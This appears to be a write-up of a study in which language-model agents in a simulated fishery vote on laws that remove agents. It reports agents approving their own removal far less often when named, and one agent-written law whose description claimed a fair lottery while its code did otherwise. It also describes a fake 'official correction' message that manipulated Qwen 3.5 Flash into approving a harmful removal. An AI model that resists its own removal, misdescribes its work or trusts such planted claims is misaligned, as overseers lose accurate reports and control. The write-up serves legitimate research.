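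Voters approved the removal on 8 per cent of ballots when it took effect immediately and the preview named the agent, but on 55 per cent when it was deferred. They approved the harmless law on 60 per cent of ballots when it was immediate and 63 per cent when it was deferred, so they didn't just like deferral.

If five agents voted independently at these rates, the immediate removal would pass in about 0.5 per cent of votes and the deferred one in 59 per cent. But copies of one model do not vote independently. Haiku 4.5 rejected the immediate removal on all 60 ballots and approved the deferred one on all 60.

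A second experiment separated the timing from the name.

| Removal | Agent not named | Agent named |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 15% | 9% |
| Deferred | 55% | 33% |

*Share of ballots approving the removal.*

Timing mattered more overall than whether a law named an agent, but naming the voter had a large effect. When a deferred law named the voter, approval fell from 54 to 15 per cent, compared with a drop from 56 to 51 per cent when it named another agent.

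Most voters understood that the deferred law could remove someone. Two thirds mentioned the removal when explaining their vote after reading the summary, and 80 per cent did so after reading the full code instead. Approval of the deferred removal was 74 per cent with the summary and 35 per cent with the code. Approval of the immediate removal was also lower with the code, at 4 per cent compared with 12.

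### How instructions changed consent

In another set of ballots, Rehm kept the same law, which immediately removed one named agent, and varied only the circumstances, the agent's name and an added note. Without a note, voters agreed to their own removal on 4 per cent of ballots when fish were plentiful and 34 per cent under fatal scarcity. Under scarcity, a note about duty to the community raised this to 91 per cent, and a note about self-interest lowered it to 2.5 per cent.

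The paper attributes this swing to a single sentence, but each note is a short paragraph. The note about duty also endorses removing agents and promises that sacrifice will be rewarded. Rehm therefore treats the note's effect as an upper bound on the effect of framing.

Another note required a documented violation and a prior warning before any removal. It lowered approval for removing another agent by 28 percentage points, compared with 10 for a note saying that the removed agent would not survive. The larger effect doesn't necessarily mean that the models care more about procedure than survival, because the proposed law met none of the procedural conditions and voting against it was therefore correct under the note's rules.

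### Inconsistency or a reasonable response?

Some of these changes are sensible, because the immediate and deferred versions of the replayed law set different thresholds and the deferred one might never remove anyone. Groups passed 66 deferred removal laws in the game, and only 24 of those were in runs that later removed a member, compared with 28 of the 31 laws whose preview named someone.

When fish are plentiful, it makes sense to reject removing an agent immediately but keep a rule for removing one in an emergency. Voters approved immediate removal on 3 per cent of ballots and the emergency rule on 49 per cent. Deferring removal is harder to defend under fatal scarcity, where removing one agent early could save the others. But voters approved immediate removal on only 18 per cent of ballots in that case, and the emergency rule on 55 per cent.

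The notes about duty and self-interest were instructions about what to value, so an agent that follows its instructions should vote differently after reading them. This change doesn't make its preferences cyclic, but its consent reveals little beyond what whoever wrote the instructions wanted. If a developer tells every agent to sacrifice itself for the group, a unanimous vote is weak evidence that the agents would have agreed without that instruction.

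Naming the voter cut approval by almost 40 points, which looks more like inconsistency. Even without the name, the ballot listed each agent's last catch and savings, so a careful reader could work out who was at risk. Some voters may not have worked this out, in which case their preferences were stable but they didn't know what they were voting for.

Replacing the summary with the code also cut approval of the harmless law, from about 80 per cent to between 40 and 45. The code contains details that the summary leaves out, so the two versions differ in more than wording. To separate the explanations, researchers could keep the law and the facts fixed, check that each voter knows whom the law affects, and then vary the presentation. They would also need to ask the agents to compare at least three laws to find out whether their preferences form cycles, since a yes-or-no vote on one law can't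 show that.

### Drafting laws and previewing them

Nearly all the removal laws selected agents by a general rule instead of naming them in the code, so an author could learn whom its law would remove only from the preview. In the groups without extended reasoning, authors voted for their own removal laws 66 per cent of the time when the preview listed only other agents and 19 per cent of the time when it listed the author.

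The law that removed four agents shows why someone other than the author should check a proposal. The author's description mentioned a fair lottery, but the code kept the agents that had spent the least time in the game. All five had been there from the start, so they tied, and their order in the list decided who stayed. The preview listed the four agents that would leave, but it couldn't show that there had been no lottery. In these experiments, the same model wrote the laws, summarised them and voted on them. A deployment could have a different model compare the code with its description before the vote.

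Previews also missed faults that appeared only later. One group passed a law to top up poor agents' savings, but the code never took the money from the treasury. The law passed the software's test because no agent was poor at the time. Whenever an agent later needed the money, the software cancelled the payment.

Testing each law on several possible future states, as well as the current one, could expose both broken payments and deferred removals. But voters would then probably pass fewer removals, since naming the agent in a deferred law lowered approval from 55 to 33 per cent. Hiding the names is a poor way to help necessary removals pass, because it also helps unnecessary ones pass. Almost half the ballots approved a deferred removal even when the lake could feed everyone.

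Control over what voters read can matter more than the voting rule. Rehm searched for a message that would make Qwen 3.5 Flash approve the harmful removal of an agent when there was plenty of fish. A fake official correction, which claimed that fish were scarce and that the agent had agreed to leave, raised approval from 3 of 40 ballots to 37. Approval would be reasonable if those claims were true, so the model's weakness was trusting them. A scheduler could prevent this attack by putting the fish stock and each agent's consent on the ballot and letting no agent edit those entries.

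Timing also seems to matter after a law passes. All seven runs in which the first removal came in the first three rounds succeeded, compared with one of the six in which it came in the seventh round or later. Healthier groups may act earlier, so this doesn't prove that early removal saved them. Still, it makes sense for a group to agree on what to do in a shortage before one happens.

When groups had a reserve, only 6 per cent of their proposals could remove members, compared with 23 per cent without one. The three agents that share 100 accelerator hours could likewise keep some hours back instead of planning to shut an agent down when the hours run out. However, the agents in the fishery had to pass a law before they could spend the reserve. Qwen 3.5 Flash passed one in all five runs with a reserve, and Sonnet 4.5 and Mistral Large 3 in three each, but the other five models never did. A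 developer who sets up a reserve may therefore also need to write the rule for releasing it.
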